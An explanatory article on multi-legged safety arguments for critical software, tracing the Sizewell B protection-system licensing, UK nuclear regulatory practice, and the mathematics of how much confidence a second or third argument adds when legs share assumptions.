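# Multi-legged safety arguments: how much confidence a second, different argument adds

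## What is a multi-legged argument?

A multi-legged argument uses two or more separate lines of reasoning, called legs, to support one claim about a system's safety. Engineers and regulators have used such arguments for critical software in nuclear power, defence and air traffic control. They hope that if one leg proves faulty, another will still support the claim.

The makers of software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency might claim that it fails less than once in every 1,000 times the reactor needs it. To support this, they run the software through several thousand simulated emergencies without a failure. Separately, they prove mathematically that the program meets its specification, the written statement of what it must do. If a reviewer rejects the proof, the tests still give some support to the claim, and vice versa. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) used this pairing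 in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, an early attempt at a theory of multi-legged arguments. Engineers had by then relied on such arguments for years without a theory.

### Claims, evidence and confidence

A multi-legged argument is usually part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) writes that safety cases arose in response to several disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. The rail, automotive, aviation and medical sectors have since adopted them. Hawkins describes most safety cases as inductive, meaning that the evidence makes the claim probable but doesn't prove it.

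In a safety case, a claim is a statement that is either true or false, and evidence is whatever the makers have gathered to support it, such as a test record or a completed proof. An assumption is a condition that the argument takes as true. In the reactor example, the testing leg assumes that the simulated emergencies resemble the ones the software will meet in service. It also assumes that the oracle, which is whatever decides whether a test's output is right, is correct. The proof leg assumes that the specification captures what the engineers need from the software. If they left a dangerous situation out of the specification, even a flawless proof would not reveal the omission.

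The claim here is that a protection system's probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails when called on to act, is below 1 in 1,000. Confidence is a different probability, the one an assessor gives to that claim being true, and doubt is one minus confidence. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, treat confidence as the strength of one person's belief, where that person is the regulator or anyone else who must decide whether to accept the system.

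An assessor may be "99% confident that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000". The 99% describes the assessor's confidence, and the 1 in 1,000 describes the software. The two probabilities are easy to confuse because they appear in the same sentence. A further thousand tests without a failure would raise the assessor's confidence without changing the software's reliability.

One body of evidence supports many claims, with a different level of confidence in each. The same test record might justify high confidence in a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below 1 in 1,000 and very little in a pfd below 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Wright therefore hold the claim fixed when they compare how much confidence different arguments give.

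A leg is one line of argument, consisting of assumptions, evidence and reasoning, that supports the claim without needing the other lines. Legs need not establish the same thing. In Bloomfield and Littlewood's version of the example, the testing leg gives a statistical conclusion that 4,603 demands without a failure justify 99% confidence in the claim, provided that the assumptions hold. The proof leg is meant to show something stronger, that the software has no faults at all. Software without faults has a pfd below 1 in 1,000, so the proof supports the claim too, though only the tests address that number directly. If the proof's assumption is true, the claim is certain. If it is false, Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously give the proof no credit.

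### Legs and subclaims

Most branches in a safety case are subclaims rather than legs. Hawkins works through the case for a pump that delivers insulin to patients. The top claim, that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, rests on three subclaims: that the makers have dealt adequately with the risks of low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The argument needs all three, so excellent evidence about blood sugar can't make up for inadequate protection against infection.

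We can tell the two structures apart by removing one branch and checking whether the claim still has support. Without the proof, the test record still supports the claim about the reactor software, so the proof and the testing are legs. Without the branch on infection, nobody has grounds to call the pump safe, however good the other two branches are. The same check works inside a leg. "The oracle is correct" is a premise of the testing leg, because it supports nothing by itself and the leg fails without it.

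*A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) calls the two structures "alternative" and "complementary" arguments. In its example of an alternative argument, the evidence that a system is fit for use is again conclusive tests and formal verification. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) uses terms from logic instead. A conjunctive argument requires every premise to be true, while in a disjunctive argument any single premise can support the conclusion.

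The labels matter because the usual diagrams do not show the difference. Safety engineers commonly draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, which uses boxes and arrows, and an arrow from a subclaim looks the same as an arrow from a leg. Herd and colleagues observe that experts must judge which is meant. Anyone who wants to calculate confidence has to make that judgement first. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026) describes a method by Hobbs and Lloyd in which the assessor must mark every step of the argument as conjunctive or disjunctive before propagating any numbers up through it.

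If an assessor mistakes subclaims for legs, the pump seems well supported even though nobody has looked at infection. With the opposite mistake, each additional leg counts as one more claim that could be false, so the calculated confidence falls as the evidence grows. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, describe a version of this second problem in their own earlier work. They had treated all branches as premises that must hold together, and confidence in the top claim always came out very low, almost regardless of the argument. They no longer recommend that calculation for general use.

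Bloomfield and Rushby object, however, to the word "alternative" if it suggests that a reviewer who dislikes one leg may simply use the other. Their example is the claim that a program contains no unreachable code, which is leftover instructions that should never run but that a fault might trigger. One leg is testing, and the other is static analysis, which examines the program's text without running it. Each leg rules out some of the ways the claim could be false. Bloomfield and Rushby would accept the claim only after judging both legs sound, and would then measure confidence by everything the two legs together have ruled out. They also add a premise that the legs are different enough for the combination to be adequate, and this premise needs its own support.

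Their objection means that the striking-out test can establish whether any support remains after a leg is removed, but not whether that support is enough to put the system into service. An argument therefore still has two legs if a regulator requires both a proof and a test record. A reviewer who finds one leg wrong cannot always strike it out and rely on the other as before, because the reason it was wrong may affect the other leg too.

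### Four ways to build two legs

Bloomfield and Littlewood list four kinds of two-legged argument that engineers have built. A British defence standard for safety-critical software suggested one of them, which pairs logical proof with statistical testing. These two legs differ in their evidence, their assumptions and even the form of their conclusions.

In another kind, one leg argues that a competent organisation built the software by good procedures, and the other argues from static analysis and operational testing of the finished software. Both rely on expert judgement, since no formula converts the quality of a development process into a failure rate. The safety case for the protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, took this form. One leg can also undermine the other, because an examiner who finds many mistakes in the product will start to doubt that the process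 was good.

The legs may be deliberately unequal, with a full leg that contains most of the evidence and a simple one that exists only to make up for potentially serious weaknesses in the first. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a British regulation on air traffic software as the model. The designers of the simple leg need to know where the full leg is likely to fail, or they will compensate for the wrong weaknesses.

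At the other extreme, two teams of analysts may judge exactly the same evidence without communicating, so that the legs differ only in the people. This protects against a mistake by one team, and Littlewood and Wright find it plausible where hard evidence is scarce and much depends on judgement. It does not protect against a defect in the evidence, which both teams share.

The choice among these designs depends on what the second leg is for. Bloomfield and Littlewood argue that a second leg is needed because a single argument can rest on doubtful assumptions or thin evidence. The proof that the reactor software meets its specification rests on a doubtful assumption, that the specification is right, which checking the proof cannot confirm. Tests can help if the testers judge the results against what the engineers need rather than against the specification. If the software then behaves well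 through thousands of demands, an assessor has more reason to think that the specification left out nothing important.

When evidence is thin, the two legs can be combined the other way round. If the makers begin with testing but cannot test for long enough to reach the confidence they want, extensive static analysis can add a different kind of support. It is useful to distinguish the two weaknesses because more testing makes up for a shortage of tests but does little to address the worry that the tests resemble the wrong emergencies. Bloomfield and Littlewood mention a third weakness, faulty reasoning from sound assumptions and good evidence, but set it aside for simplicity.

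### The comparison with redundant channels

The idea of multi-legged arguments comes largely from the design of the systems they describe. A reactor's protection system often has two channels, either of which can shut the reactor down alone. Engineers call this a 1-out-of-2 system, and it fails only if both channels fail on the same demand. Two identical channels would share every design mistake, so engineers may make them different, for instance by having one monitor temperature and the other pressure.

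Bloomfield and Littlewood apply the idea to arguments. A reviewer who rejects a claim if either leg counts against it will accept a false claim only if both legs are misleading. Some practical designs for arguments closely resemble those for systems. Two teams working on the same evidence are like two channels that separate groups have built to the same requirements, and the full leg paired with a simple one is like a complicated main channel with a simple backup.

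A multi-legged argument has redundancy in its reasoning, even if the machine has none. The reactor software could be a single program on a single computer and still have two legs supporting its safety claim. Conversely, the safety case for a machine with two shutdown channels may rest on one line of argument. Herd and colleagues use one mathematical operation for backup measures, either of which would control a hazard, and another for separate bodies of evidence about the same claim.

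The comparison with hardware channels is limited. A channel's reliability is a fact about equipment, and engineers can count its failures. Confidence in an argument, however, depends on how probable an assessor finds its assumptions, and two competent assessors may differ. Legs also interfere with each other in ways that have no ready parallel in hardware. For example, a single test failure of a type that the proof was supposed to exclude immediately refutes the proof leg's conclusion.

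If two legs each give 90% confidence and are independent, together they give 99%. Independence here means that learning that one leg has misled us would not change the probability that the other has. Littlewood and Wright are sceptical of this calculation for arguments, because studies of differently designed software channels have found independence extremely hard to achieve. In the reactor example, they expect doubt about the specification to be associated with doubt about the oracle. People who misunderstood what the reactor needs could write that misunderstanding into both.

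An inability argument is an argument that an AI model is safe in some respect because it lacks the ability to cause the harm. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that safety cases for AI systems generally make yes-or-no claims, so a decision-maker still needs to know how much confidence the claim deserves. When a developer offers several kinds of evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that confidence depends, as it does for the reactor software, on whether they are separate legs and on which assumptions they all share.

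## How have two-legged arguments been used for nuclear protection software?

Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor in Suffolk, was the first reactor in Britain with a computerised primary safety system, as The Independent reported before it opened. Westinghouse designed the reactor and supplied the protection software. Nuclear Electric, which would run the station, had to persuade the regulator of the time, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII), that the software was safe enough. Nuclear Electric's argument had two legs, one about how well Westinghouse had built the software and one about what examining the finished product revealed.

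The Sizewell B reactor has two protection systems. They shut the reactor down automatically when plant conditions reach a safety limit, and they start emergency equipment that limits the consequences of a failure (Ward, 1993, *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System*). The computerised one, the Primary Protection System, has four channels that run identical copies of the software, and it acts when two of the four signal that action is needed. This duplication guards against a broken component, but a mistake in the program is present in all four copies.

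The secondary system uses hard-wired circuits instead of software. In 1989 a minister told Parliament that the primary system would protect against all faults and the secondary only against the "less unlikely" ones (Hansard, 1989). The secondary system would therefore not back up the computerised primary system against the rarest faults.

According to *Limits to Dependability Assurance* (Littlewood, 2007), the primary and secondary systems together needed a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 10 million. The designers divided this into 1 in 10,000 for the primary system and 1 in 1,000 for the secondary. Multiplying the two figures gives the required pfd only if the systems fail independently.

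Outside experts doubted that anyone could show this much about so large a program. According to The Independent, the British Computer Society's group on safety-critical software wrote to Nuclear Electric that it was "unsatisfactory" to depend on every item in a program of 100,000 lines. The group also found gaps in the demonstration that the program met its specification.

### Why testing alone was not enough

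If a bridge survives a load of 10 tonnes, engineers can usually assume that it will survive 9. They can't make the same inference about software, because a program that handles one input correctly may fail on another that differs only slightly. Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield (1998) make this comparison in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, the report of a study group that advised Britain's Health and Safety Commission after Sizewell B. Since nobody can test every input, testers have to test a sample and reason statistically.

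Showing a pfd of 1 in 10,000 with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 tests without a failure, according to *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide from Britain's present nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation. Each test of the Sizewell B software took about five minutes on average, so 46,000 tests would have occupied the test equipment day and night for about 160 days. Showing a pfd of 1 in 1,000 needs a tenth as many tests, which would take about 16 days. Showing 1 in 10 million by the same method would take more than 400 years.

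A test run of 160 days is long but possible. However, the simulated demands must also occur in the same proportions as real ones, and the testers must judge every result correctly. Littlewood and colleagues write that neither is easy to achieve. Repairing a fault found in testing also changes the design, and often the only safe course is to treat the result as a new program and begin the evaluation again.

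In 1991, the NII judged that formal methods of mathematical proof were not yet strong enough for industrial use. It also did not regard any numerical result from testing as definitive. The case for the software therefore had to depend largely on qualitative evidence.

### The special case procedure

The NII already had a "special case" procedure for equipment whose technology or manufacture rules out the usual ways of demonstrating reliability. Under it, the company that holds the site licence must propose another basis for its safety case, usually a multi-legged one. In *Software-based protection for Sizewell B*, Hunns and Wainwright (1992), who both worked for the NII, describe the version that it developed for protection software and applied to this reactor. According to a minister's answer in Hansard's *Sizewell B*, the NII also decided to publish its requirements, and it would not consent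 to the software's operation until Nuclear Electric had made an acceptable case.

Littlewood and colleagues list seven things the NII would typically want evidence of. Six concern how the makers produce, check, install and later modify the system, including the use of accepted international standards, a quality assurance programme, a correct requirements specification, and checks that engineers can trace back to that specification. The seventh is a comprehensive independent assessment of the final product.

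The evidence for the leg on build quality was about Westinghouse's methods and how well its staff had followed them. This evidence is indirect, so assessors had to use their judgement to relate it to a probability of failure on demand (pfd).

The other leg examined the product itself in several ways, including static analysis with a tool called MALPAS. Ward's title describes this analysis as "retrospective" because the software already existed.

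The computer doesn't run the source code, the text that programmers write. It runs a translated version stored in memory chips, and the translation could introduce an error that static analysis of the source code would miss. Ward cites work by two Nuclear Electric engineers, Pavey and Winsborrow, on showing that the chips' contents are equivalent to the source code. If they are, what analysts learn about the source code also holds for the program that the reactor uses.

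The third technique was dynamic testing, in which testers run the complete system and feed it simulated plant signals. The NII's procedure called for signals selected from the range that the system would meet in operation. Dynamic testing can expose problems in how hardware and software interact that nobody would find by reading the code.

Nuclear Electric's assessment was unusually thorough. Littlewood and colleagues describe the effort as comparable to the developer's, whereas defence projects aimed to limit independent assessment to perhaps a few percent of the development budget. An independent assessor normally reviews the legs of a safety case rather than producing one. At Sizewell B, however, the assessors used different techniques from the supplier's and generated different evidence, and part of their work became a separate leg.

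Experience at Sizewell and experiments elsewhere gave some reason to use several techniques in this leg. They suggested that expert review of code can be very effective, but that different kinds of review tend to catch different kinds of fault.

### From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000

In 1991 the NII judged that a claim of 1 in 10,000 was possible if the software fully satisfied the special case procedure, but that 1 in 100,000 was impracticable to demonstrate. After reviewing the evidence, the regulators were not confident enough in 1 in 10,000 and accepted 1 in 1,000 instead. Littlewood reports that they licensed the reactor once assessors had judged the secondary system to be ten times better than previously thought. The secondary system's figure went from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, so the product of the two systems' figures was still 1 in 10 million.

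If the secondary system covered only the more frequent faults, as the minister had said in 1989, its better rating did not improve protection against the rare ones. The weaker claim may still have been tolerable. Littlewood and colleagues note that, within a range, the reliability of individual control and protection components had little effect on the overall risk at Sizewell B, because the plant as a whole had so much redundancy.

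The assessors, including the regulator, agreed that the evidence supported a claim of 1 in 1,000. Others wanted Nuclear Electric to run a statistical test as well, using simulated demands that matched the mix of real ones. They expected the test to increase confidence in the same claim, not to justify a stronger one. By the arithmetic above, it would have needed about 16 days of machine time, plus the work of preparing the demands and checking the results. Littlewood and colleagues saw no objective way to decide whether the extra confidence was necessary.

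The regulators' confidence in either figure is unknown. In Littlewood's informal reconstruction, they had some confidence in 1 in 10,000, but not enough, so they claimed 1 in 1,000 and treated it as true. Moving to a weaker claim is sound, since the same evidence always supports it with at least as much confidence. In his example, about 4,600 failure-free tests give 50% confidence in a pfd of roughly 1 in 6,700, 90% in 1 in 2,000 and 99% in 1 in 1,000. At Sizewell B, however, nobody had a comparable calculation for expert judgements about build quality and static analysis, so weakening the claim by a factor of ten may have added a great deal of confidence or only a little.

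### The current British rules

The two legs are now standard practice for computer-based safety systems at British nuclear sites. ONR calls them "production excellence" and "independent confidence building". The 2008 issue of the regulator's guide, *Computer Based Safety Systems*, already used these terms. The 2023 issue is due for a major review in December 2026.

Production excellence is a demonstration that the makers did good work at every stage, from the first specification to the commissioned system. They must show that they followed current technical standards, ran a modern quality management system and tested every function. People who took no part in the specification and design must do the checks before installation.

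In independent confidence building, a team from outside the supplier thoroughly examines the finished system. The team looks for faults in the final software, checks the design and production processes, and assesses the whole testing programme. It normally starts only after the manufacturer has completed its own checks, so that the team examines the version that will go into service.

The procedure applies whenever a company claims a pfd lower than about 3 in 10, which covers almost any useful safety system. More important systems require more work. For the most important class, a company may not claim a pfd lower than 1 in 10,000, the same limit the NII chose in 1991. ONR accepts that better techniques might one day justify a lower pfd.

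The same tools have remained in use. Modern Power Systems reported that the engineering firm Atkins would use MALPAS to verify software for Hinkley Point C, a reactor site under construction, and that this would be the largest formal proof yet completed with the tool.

#### When one leg is weak

If assessors find a weakness in production, the company must carry out "compensating activities" aimed at that weakness. For example, if the supplier reviewed part of its code poorly, the company might have analysts run a static analysis tool over that part. It could not then count the same analysis again as independent confidence building. That leg would need something suitably different, such as a different static analysis tool, which ONR accepts.

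Many mistakes in a product are evidence against the process that produced it. When confidence building reveals faults, ONR therefore requires the company to correct them and to re-examine the production process to establish that similar errors have not arisen elsewhere. The company must then repeat enough of the independent examination to show that the corrected system is satisfactory.

If one leg is stronger, the regulator may ask less of the other, but "both legs need to be sound". A company cannot abandon a failed leg and rely on the other. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly would accept a claim only after judging both legs sound.

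#### What "independent" means

In the guide, independence depends mainly on who does the work and how. The confidence-building team must be separate from the supplier and the people who specified the system. Where reasonably practicable, it should also use different checking methods, and its static analysis tools should differ from the designers'. For the most important systems, another group judges whether the chosen combination of checks is adequate.

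These rules make two groups less likely to make the same mistake, but they do not establish independence in the probabilistic sense defined earlier. Two separate teams with different tools may still share a mistaken belief about how the reactor behaves.

Some evidence also bears on both legs. If the supplier has already done statistical testing, ONR expects the independent team only to assess whether it was adequate, not to repeat it. A mistake in the original tests then affects both legs unless the team notices it. Ready-made commercial devices present another difficulty, because both legs need information from the manufacturer. For instance, an independent team cannot do static analysis without access to the code.

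### Defence and air traffic control

British defence and aviation authorities divided their arguments differently. The Ministry of Defence's standard for safety-critical software, Defence Standard 00-55, was still a draft in 1989, when a member of Parliament asked whether the government would extend it to the new reactors. Its 1997 issue suggested pairing logical proof with statistical testing, one of the four designs that Bloomfield and Littlewood list. At Sizewell B, by contrast, the critics found that statistical testing was missing.

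The Civil Aviation Authority's SW01, a 2001 regulation on software for air traffic services, is the model for pairing a full leg with a simple one. A short argument is easier to check, and reviewers are less likely to overlook a mistake in it, but it may support the claim only weakly if the full leg fails.

By 2007 Littlewood was citing another defence standard, 00-56, for its advice to use a "diverse two-legged argument". He noted that it gave no guidance on how much confidence the second leg adds.

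### What both legs took for granted

The two legs of the Sizewell B argument used different evidence, produced by different people, but both concerned the same software for the same reactor and relied on several of the same assumptions.

The most important assumption shared by both legs was that the requirements were right. A British nuclear safety case usually starts from a list of the known faults that could begin an accident. Engineers use this list to work out what the protection system must do, and they write this down as a specification. If the specification left out a dangerous condition, Westinghouse's staff could still follow excellent procedures and build what it described, and static analysts could still confirm that the code matched it, so both legs would look good.

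Littlewood and colleagues write that errors made at this early stage generally have the most serious impact. The regulators knew this, so the special case procedure called for evidence that the specification was correct. ONR now expects the independent team to check that the specification is adequate. Such a review makes an omission less likely, but both legs of the argument then depend on its result.

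Both legs also relied on assumptions about which demands the reactor would make and how often. A pfd is an average over demands, so a fault's contribution to it depends on how often the conditions that trigger the fault arise. Testers need the expected pattern of demands to choose their simulations. Assessors who infer a pfd from good build quality also depend on that pattern, though less obviously, because they must assume that the conditions that trigger the remaining faults will be rare.

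Finally, the supplier's own tests and the independent dynamic tests both compared the system's behaviour with an expected answer. If both groups of testers derived those answers from the same specification, a mistake in it would lead both to accept wrong behaviour. Using a different team or static analysis tool would not remove that problem.

Bloomfield and Littlewood give another reason to expect such assumptions to fail together. If engineers discovered that their tests had misrepresented real operation, they would have to ask whether they had understood the plant well enough to specify the software correctly.

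### Did anyone measure the gain?

Nobody appears to have measured how much confidence the second leg added at Sizewell B. To measure it, the regulators would have had to state their confidence in the same claim twice, first on the evidence of build quality alone and then with the independent assessment included. A count of the faults that the independent assessors found and the supplier had missed could show that the second examination was worth doing, but not how likely the claim was to be true afterwards.

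The reactor's later record cannot settle the question. Littlewood said in 2007 that no software failures had been reported in operation, but a protection system acts only when something goes wrong, and a reactor produces far too few real demands to test a claim of this kind. To establish from service alone, with 99% confidence, that the software fails on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands, it would have to handle about 4,600 demands without a failure.

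Littlewood and colleagues found the case for several legs intuitively appealing but "surprisingly difficult to put on a more formal footing". They asked for general methods of combining different kinds of evidence, preferably with numbers, and for a detailed record of the Sizewell B licensing while the participants still remembered it. A quarter of a century later, ONR still assesses software mainly on qualitative evidence and leaves its inspectors to judge how much weight each leg deserves. Researchers have tried to calculate how much confidence a second leg adds, among them Bloomfield and Littlewood, who used simple models of two legs whose assumptions might both be false.

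## How much does a second leg add when the legs share doubts?

In Bloomfield and Littlewood's models, the gain from a second leg depends mainly on how likely it is that both legs' assumptions are false. If that is unlikely, the second leg removes most of the doubt caused by the first leg's assumptions, but it may add nothing if the two sets of assumptions are always false together. The algebra below follows their 2004 paper. *Multi-Legged Arguments* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2003) is an earlier conference version of the work. Their values for the doubts, and the further values worked out here, are illustrations rather than estimates for a real reactor.

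### Where 4,603 demands come from

Suppose the reactor software has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of exactly 1 in 1,000. It handles any one demand correctly with probability 0.999, and n demands in a row with probability 0.999^n. That is about 37% for 1,000 demands, 10% for 2,302 and just under 1% for 4,603. Software with a worse pfd would be even less likely to succeed, so software that violates the claim has at most a 1% chance of handling 4,603 demands without a failure.

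This is how often bad software would pass the test, but confidence, as used here, depends on how probable it is that software which has passed is bad. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, also calculate this second probability. Their assessor starts with no information about the software and treats every pfd between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n demands without a failure, this assessor's doubt that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000 is 0.999^(n+1), so 99% confidence takes 4,602 demands. The two methods differ by a single demand, but an assessor with a different starting opinion would need a different number.

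Both calculations make the testing leg's familiar assumptions about the simulated emergencies and the oracle, and also assume that the demands are statistically independent. Littlewood and Wright find independence reasonable for a reactor, because real demands are likely to be far apart in time.

### The limit on a single leg

A testing leg leaves two kinds of doubt. Evidence doubt, a, is the doubt that remains even if all the assumptions are true, which is 0.01 after 4,603 demands. Assumption doubt, p, is the probability that at least one assumption is false.

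With probability 1 − p the assumptions are true, and the doubt about the claim is a. With probability p they are false, and Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously treat the claim as false too. Adding the two cases gives

total doubt ≤ a(1 − p) + p.

If a and p are both 0.01, the bound is 0.0199, so an assessor who is 99% sure of the assumptions has about twice as much doubt as one who is certain of them.

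More testing reduces only a, so it can't bring the bound below p, which is still 0.01. A run of 6,905 demands would bring a down to 0.001 and the bound to about 0.011. Running 9,206 demands, twice as many as in the original test, would bring the bound to 0.0101.

The real doubt may be lower than the bound. Software can be reliable even if its testers simulated the wrong mix of emergencies, but the test record doesn't show how likely that is.

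The formula also uses the same p before and after the tests. Strictly, p should be the assessor's doubt about the assumptions after seeing the test results, which can change that doubt. Thousands of demands without a failure might suggest that the software is good, or that the oracle accepts wrong answers.

### Two testing legs

Now suppose two testing legs have different assumptions. One team might derive its simulated emergencies from a computer model of the plant, and another from records of past shutdowns. Let both legs have the same evidence doubt a and assumption doubt p, and let r be the probability that both sets of assumptions are false.

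Bloomfield and Littlewood add a cautious premise, that two legs with true assumptions count for no more than one. There are then four cases:

- Both sets of assumptions are true, and the doubt is at most a.
- Only the first set is true, and the doubt is a.
- Only the second set is true, and the doubt is a.
- Both sets are false, and the claim counts as false.

The first three cases together have probability 1 − r, so

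total doubt ≤ a(1 − r) + r.

This is the one-leg formula with r in place of p. The second leg helps only to the extent that r is smaller than p.

Bloomfield and Littlewood set a and p to 0.1, which gives 81% confidence for a single leg. If the two sets of assumptions are independent, r is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and confidence rises to 89.1%. If r is 0.05, confidence rises only to 85.5%, and if r is 0.1, it stays at 81%.

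The legs are strongly dependent even at an r of 0.05, small as that number is. If the first leg's assumptions turn out to be false, the probability that the second leg's are also false rises from 10% to 50%. With an r of 0.1, it rises to 100%.

We can also subtract one formula from the other to find the gain directly:

gain in confidence = (1 − a)(p − r).

The second leg helps only when the first leg's assumptions are false and its own are true, which has probability p − r. In that case, the second leg provides confidence 1 − a. With r at 0.05, the gain is 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5 percentage points.

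#### A condition that does not fit

The 2004 paper derives the two-leg formula for a special case that it calls "mutually exclusive" assumptions. As printed, the condition means that the two legs' sets of assumptions are never both true. At least one set would then always be false, so p would be at least 0.5, which contradicts the paper's own value of 0.1. The formula is still correct, because it requires only the premise that two sound legs count for no more than one. With p at 0.1 and r at 0.05, both sets are true 85% of the time.

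#### How cautious is the premise?

The result depends heavily on this premise. Under it, two testing legs can never give more than 1 − a, or 90%, the confidence one leg would give if its assumptions were certain. Bloomfield and Littlewood also try the opposite extreme, in which the claim is certain whenever both legs are sound, though they call this perhaps unrealistically optimistic. With independent assumptions, confidence is then 97.2% instead of 89.1%.

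For two test records, the added confidence probably lies between the extremes. An evidence doubt of 0.1 corresponds to about 2,302 demands without a failure. If both sets of assumptions were true, an assessor could pool the two records into one of 4,604 demands, and the evidence doubt would fall to 0.01. Overall confidence would then be 96.4%. Multiplying the two legs' doubts of 0.19 gives the same result.

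The cautious premise therefore understates the value of extra evidence. Bloomfield and Littlewood chose it to isolate the effect of assumption doubt. By that measure, independent assumptions recover 8.1 of the 9 points lost to assumption doubt.

Engineers might increase confidence further by choosing the second leg's assumptions to avoid the first leg's weaknesses, an approach known as forced diversity. If this halved r from 0.01 to 0.005, confidence would rise from 89.1% to 89.55%. The gain is small in this example because little doubt about the assumptions was left. Bloomfield and Littlewood also expect a tradeoff, since legs allowed fewer assumptions usually need more evidence to support the same claim.

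### Testing and proof

The result is different when a test record is paired with a mathematical proof, because a proof has no evidence doubt in this model. With an assumption doubt of 0.1, the proof alone gives 90% confidence, compared with 81% for testing alone.

Since the claim is certain whenever the proof's assumption is true, doubt can come only from the cases in which that assumption is false. In some of them the testing leg's assumptions are true, and the doubt is a. In the rest both legs' assumptions are false, and the claim counts as false. If p is now the proof's assumption doubt, then

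total doubt ≤ a(p − r) + r.

With independent assumptions, this is 0.1 × 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.019, so the two legs together give 98.1% confidence. That is more than the proof gives alone, and more than testing could give alone even if its assumptions were certain.

Bloomfield and Littlewood calculate this case only for independent assumptions, though they think independence is unlikely. When the doubts overlap, the same formula gives 94.5% confidence at r = 0.05 and 90% at r = 0.1. The proof alone also gave 90%, so at r = 0.1 the testing leg adds nothing.

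| Probability that both legs' assumptions are false (r) | Two testing legs | Testing and proof |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 99% |
| 0.01 (independent) | 89.1% | 98.1% |
| 0.05 | 85.5% | 94.5% |
| 0.1 (always false together) | 81% | 90% |

*Confidence in the claim when the evidence doubt of a testing leg and the assumption doubt of every leg are 0.1. These are illustrative values.*

In every row, testing with proof gives more confidence than two testing legs. Part of the difference comes from model assumptions that favor proofs. For example, an assessor who worries that a verification tool may contain a mistake must include that possibility in p, or the proof will look stronger than it is.

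Adding the testing leg to the proof raises confidence by (1 − a)(p − r), the same formula as for adding a second testing leg to the first. An assessor can use it to decide where more work would help. In the row where r is 0.05, confidence is 94.5%. Doubling the test from 2,302 to 4,604 demands would reduce a from 0.1 to 0.01 but raise confidence only to 94.95%. If the engineers instead halved r, perhaps by having the testers derive their expected answers without using the specification, confidence would rise to 96.75%.

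All these figures assume that the tests go well. A test failure that refutes the proof would leave only the testing leg. Bloomfield and Littlewood note that this leg could still give 99% confidence in a pfd below 1 in 1,000 with one failure and 6,635 successful demands, if its assumptions hold. But Littlewood and Wright point out that a regulator could not license safety-critical software containing a known fault.

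Finding a value for r is the hardest part in practice. Bloomfield and Littlewood call assigning numbers to the many quantities in such formulas a "huge difficulty". But r can be no larger than the smaller of the two assumption doubts, and the table's last row shows what remains in that worst case.

### Why more legs stop helping

If two legs leave too much doubt, adding a third may help, depending on where the remaining doubt comes from.

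Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that every leg relies on one shared assumption, such as that the engineers have correctly understood what the reactor needs. It is false with probability 0.05, and then every leg fails. Each leg also has a doubt of its own of 0.1, which is independent of the others. For n legs,

total doubt = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1^n.

| Number of legs | Total doubt | Total doubt if an assessor wrongly treats the legs as independent |
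|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.145 | 0.145 |
| 2 | 0.0595 | 0.021 |
| 3 | 0.051 | 0.003 |

The second leg is well worth having because it removes more than half of the doubt. The third removes less than one percentage point. A fourth would remove less than a tenth of a point, and no number of legs would bring the doubt below 5%.

An assessor who assumes the legs are independent gets the right-hand column by multiplying 0.145 by itself. This understates the doubt by a factor of almost three with two legs and about 17 with three. The error grows with each added leg, so wrongly assuming independence does the most harm in arguments with many legs.

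Adding legs can't reduce the doubt about an assumption they all share, just as adding demands to the single testing leg could not reduce the doubt about whether the demands were realistic. To lower this floor, somebody has to examine the shared assumption. With two legs, halving the doubt about it from 0.05 to 0.025 would reduce total doubt from 0.0595 to about 0.035, a far larger reduction than a third leg would achieve.

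Bloomfield and Rushby's method of calculating confidence includes this limit. They state the conditions that a step of an argument depends on as a "sideclaim", and they multiply confidence in the step by confidence in the sideclaim. If the sideclaim is the shared assumption and confidence in it is 0.95, the result cannot exceed 0.95, however many branches the step has.

### How many independent sources are they worth?

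Statisticians met a similar limit when they studied how to combine the forecasts of several experts. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. If there are n sources and the correlation between every pair is ρ, the equivalent number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

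in the form that Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give it. A correlation of 0 means that one source's error tells us nothing about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that the errors rise and fall together perfectly.

The formula comes from comparing two averages. Suppose each source's error has variance σ², a measure of its typical size. The average of m independent sources has error variance σ²/m, because their errors partly cancel. The errors of correlated sources cancel less, so the average of n of them has error variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The equivalent number of independent sources is the m that makes the two variances equal.

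Two sources with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.33 independent ones, and ten are worth 1.82. As the number of sources grows, the equivalent number of independent ones approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so even a thousand such sources are worth less than two. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) shows that the same limit holds for large groups of experts who state probabilities instead of estimating quantities.

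The limit exists for the same reason as the floor on doubt. When the correlation is positive, we can think of each source's error as a part shared by all the sources plus a part of its own. Averaging shrinks the separate parts but not the shared part.

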